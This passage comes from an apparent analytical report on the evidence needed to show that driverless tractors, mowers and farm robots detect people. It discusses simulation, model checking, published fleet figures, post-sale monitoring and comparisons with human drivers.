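Simulation can provide very many encounters. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes the idea of running driving software for tens of billions of miles in a virtual world, and a computer could probably run 30,000 tractor encounters overnight. However, if the simulator makes one person in 1,000 easier to detect than in reality, the tractor could miss that person in the field even after a billion successful simulated runs.

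Simulation is more useful for finding failures. Once engineers confirm a simulated failure in a physical test with a dummy, the result is useful no matter how inaccurate the simulator is in other situations.

Probabilistic model checking calculates the exact probability of a bad outcome by examining every possible sequence of events in a model, rather than by running the model many times. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* applies this method to the strawberry robot mentioned earlier, whose ultraviolet lamp can injure people's eyes.

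The researchers modelled the person, the robot and the detection system separately, and all three move forward one step at a time. A person may be more than 7 metres from the robot, between 3 and 7 metres away, or closer than 3 metres, which counts as an injury. At each step there is a set probability that the person comes closer. It is 100% for someone curious who doesn't know the danger, and between 30% and 50% for someone who does. The robot pauses if it detects the person in time. The researchers compared three detection systems:

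| Detection system | Detects people beyond 7 m | Detects people at 3 to 7 m | Reduction in risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, or broken | 0% | 0% | None |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | About 10 times |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About 100 times |

People's awareness of the danger reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level. This result helps a designer choose between a better sensor and a louder warning, and the researchers intended the method mainly for this early stage of design.

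The 100-fold risk reduction depends on assumed detection rates, so it is not evidence that any real robot reduces risk that much. The researchers also convert the reductions into safety integrity levels 1 and 2, grades used in IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard. A reader could easily mistake these grades for test results.

The model also assumes that detection at each step is independent of detection at earlier steps. If a person spends one step in each of the two outer zones, the high-performance system misses them both times in one case out of 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If it instead misses the same people each time, perhaps because leaves hide them, it misses one person in 100 both times. Model checking can calculate the consequences of such assumptions precisely, but only measurements in a polytunnel can show which assumption is right.

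### Published fleet figures from 2025 and 2026

Several companies have published figures on how much work their machines have done. John Deere (2025) reports on GUSS orchard sprayers, made by a company it was then taking over. One person can supervise up to eight of these sprayers. The robot maker Burro gives its totals in *Built for the Jobs Your Current Automation Can’t Touch*. CommBank's *SwarmFarm's robots are putting regional Australia on the global agtech map* (2025) has figures for an Australian field robot. The last column of the table applies the rule of three, on the generous assumption that no dangerous failure occurred.

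| Fleet | Machines | Work done | Upper limit on dangerous failures |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GUSS sprayers | More than 250 | 500,000 hours, 2.6 million acres | 6 per million hours |
| Burro robots | More than 750 | More than 1 million hours, 200,000 miles | 3 per million hours |
| SwarmFarm robots | More than 250 | Over 10 million acres | Cannot be calculated without hours |
| Deere tillage tractors at one dealer, 2025 | 7 | 13,000 acres | About 6,800 per million hours |

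The hours in the last row are an estimate, which assumes a tractor pulling an implement 12 metres wide at 10 km/h. At that rate it covers about 30 acres an hour, so 13,000 acres would take roughly 440 hours. Deere's technology chief told Reichenberger in November 2025 that the number of farms using the system "would round up to 100", so the system is at an early stage, and its hours will probably grow quickly.

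Some of the totals are rough. Burro's distance and hours imply an average speed of 0.2 miles an hour, so the hours probably include a lot of time spent standing still. If the robots usually drive at 2 miles an hour, they were moving for only about 100,000 hours. A press release from Burro gives 800,000 hours and 175,000 miles, while FloralDaily printed the same passage with 600,000 hours and 165,000 miles. QIC's *SwarmFarm Robotics Redefining farming with autonomy*, an investor's page, lists about 145 robots and 7 million acres. These figures differ from those in CommBank's article, perhaps because the page is older. The page also lists 300,000 "farming hours saved", which are not the same as hours worked.

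A more serious problem is that these totals measure work rather than encounters with people. A Deere engineer observes in the company's *Gaurav Bansal Helps Make Autonomous Tractors a Reality* that a field often has just one tractor and no pedestrians. That makes farming a good place to introduce driverless machines, but 1,000 safe hours may include very few tests of whether the tractor detects people.

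According to Kramer, the tractor restarts by itself after a stop for dust. If an object blocks the way, the tractor sends five pictures to remote reviewers, who decide whether it can drive around the object. If it detects a person or a vehicle, someone has to return to the field to restart it. The dealer's product manager recalls that the tractors stopped for many things they shouldn't have in 2024 and that this improved greatly in 2025. He doesn't say how many stops of each kind there were or how often the tractors failed to detect a person.

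AgNavigator's *Saga Robotics logs record season across US and UK farms* (2025) reports that robots from Saga Robotics, which took part in the light-treatment study, avoided the use of 133 tonnes of fungicides in one season and spared workers 85,200 hours of exposure to chemicals. These benefits matter in judging overall safety, but they don't show how well the robots detect people.

To assess the risk to bystanders, a buyer would need to know:

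- how many people the machines encountered, and how many of them were children;
- how often the machines stopped for a person, stopped too late or missed someone;
- the crop, weather and light at each encounter;
- which software version was running.

Developers can publish figures regularly. PlusAI (2026), which develops software for driverless trucks, updates its readiness figures every six months and expects to complete its safety case in 2027. These figures measure the company's own progress, so they cannot replace miss rates, but outsiders can use them to compare one half-year with the next.

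Some makers are more cautious about what they promise. Clearpath Robotics warns in its manual that its outdoor robots "should not be considered safe for unsupervised use around humans". Driverless machines are moving into new work. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes a Kentucky farmer who planted 2,000 acres with a retrofit kit. *Robots gather Florida sweetness* (McCullough) reports that U.S. Sugar has deployed unmanned Deere tractors, designed to run 24 hours a day, across its 255,000 acres. Results from daytime tillage in Minnesota would be weak evidence for either operation.

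### Monitoring after sale

Evidence from monitoring machines after sale is essential because real use produces encounters that engineers wouldn't think to stage. But collecting it is slow. If a hundred farms each ran one tractor for 1,000 hours a year, and each tractor met someone every 100 hours, there would be 1,000 encounters a year, and collecting 30,000 would take 30 years.

Misses are also hard to count, because a machine can't report a person it didn't detect. If Deere's system mistakes a crouching person for a rock, it stops and sends pictures to remote reviewers, who can correct it. If it mistakes the person for soil, it sends nothing, so nobody will know about the miss unless someone gets hurt or complains.

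Manufacturers could find many of these cases by storing a random sample of recordings, searching them with a larger, slower model, and having people check the results. On farms with regular staff, workers could carry radio tags, which would show when someone was near the tractor and whether it reacted. Tags wouldn't help with children or walkers, but they would give a real miss rate for workers. Late detections are also worth counting, because they are probably more common than complete misses and would give an earlier warning.

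Tractors that still have drivers would be a better source of early evidence. If 10,000 of them carried the cameras and ran the detection software without letting it control anything, they could record 100,000 encounters a year at the same rate. The driver would remain responsible for stopping, so a missed detection would not add to the danger. People may behave differently around a tractor with a driver, for instance by waving and expecting it to stop, but these encounters would be a much broader sample than a test site can offer.

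### Comparison with human operators

A machine can be an improvement without being perfect. Human drivers also fail to notice people, as the riding mower survey showed. If driverless tractors injured fewer people than human drivers do, it could be wrong to delay them until they met a much stricter standard.

Comparing automated and human drivers requires comparable crash figures for both. On US roads, companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. At one crash every 500,000 miles, human drivers would have had 1.6 over the same distance, so the robotaxis crashed almost nine times as often. The article also gives an estimate of about four crashes for human drivers, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate 3.5 times as high. Human drivers do better on both estimates, but the size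 of the difference depends heavily on which crashes people report.

Farms lack an equivalent baseline because accident records leave out encounters where the driver stopped in time. Recordings from tractors with drivers could also provide one by showing how often drivers reacted too late and whether the software would have done better.

A driverless machine with a good average safety record could hurt different people than a human driver would. A driverless tractor with cameras on all sides might be much better than a driver at detecting a child behind it, but much worse at noticing that a picker has collapsed in the next row. Evaluators should therefore compare the machine with a driver separately for people in different places and postures.

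### Evidence for a mower and for a tractor

How much evidence a learned controller needs depends on what happens after it misses someone. The table assumes the same target for every machine, one severe injury per 10 million hours, and its other inputs are illustrative. The permitted miss rate is the target divided by the number of encounters per hour and by the share of missed people who are severely injured.

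| Machine | Meets a person every | Severe injuries among people missed | Permitted misses | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mower with camera and bumper | 10 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Mower with camera only | 10 hours | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Tractor in an open field | 100 hours | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Tractor in a field that the farm keeps clear | 10,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

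A good bumper and housing reduce the evidence needed for the mower's camera by a factor of 100. They must be tested too, but that evidence is much easier to collect. Showing that they prevent severe injury in all but one contact in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with artificial hands and feet, or about 17 hours of mowing at 20 seconds per trial. The trials must include the targets that a camera is most likely to miss, such as a hand lying flat in the grass, because the calculation does not hold if the camera and the bumper both fail on the same hand. The consumer tests suggest that some mowers on sale would not meet this standard.

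If draft amendment A4 lets manufacturers replace a mower's bumper with a camera, nearly all of the evidence that the mower is safe will have to come from the camera's performance. A test in which the mower avoids a small cylinder would provide far less evidence than 300,000 varied encounters.

Mower makers also have far more machines in use. A million mowers running at once accumulate 3 million operating hours in three hours. Each time the bumper touches something the camera did not detect, the mower records a miss, usually without hurting anyone. If owners agreed to share a picture taken just before the contact, the manufacturer could find out how often the object was a person, a pet or a garden chair.

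A tractor manufacturer has no comparably harmless way to discover when its machine fails to detect a person. It can reduce the evidence needed by making encounters rarer, as the last row of the table shows, but then it needs evidence that people stay out. Showing that someone enters a field less than once every 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of observation with no entries. Cameras at gates and along paths could help collect that record before the farm buys a driverless tractor, but they too would have to detect a child who comes through the hedge.
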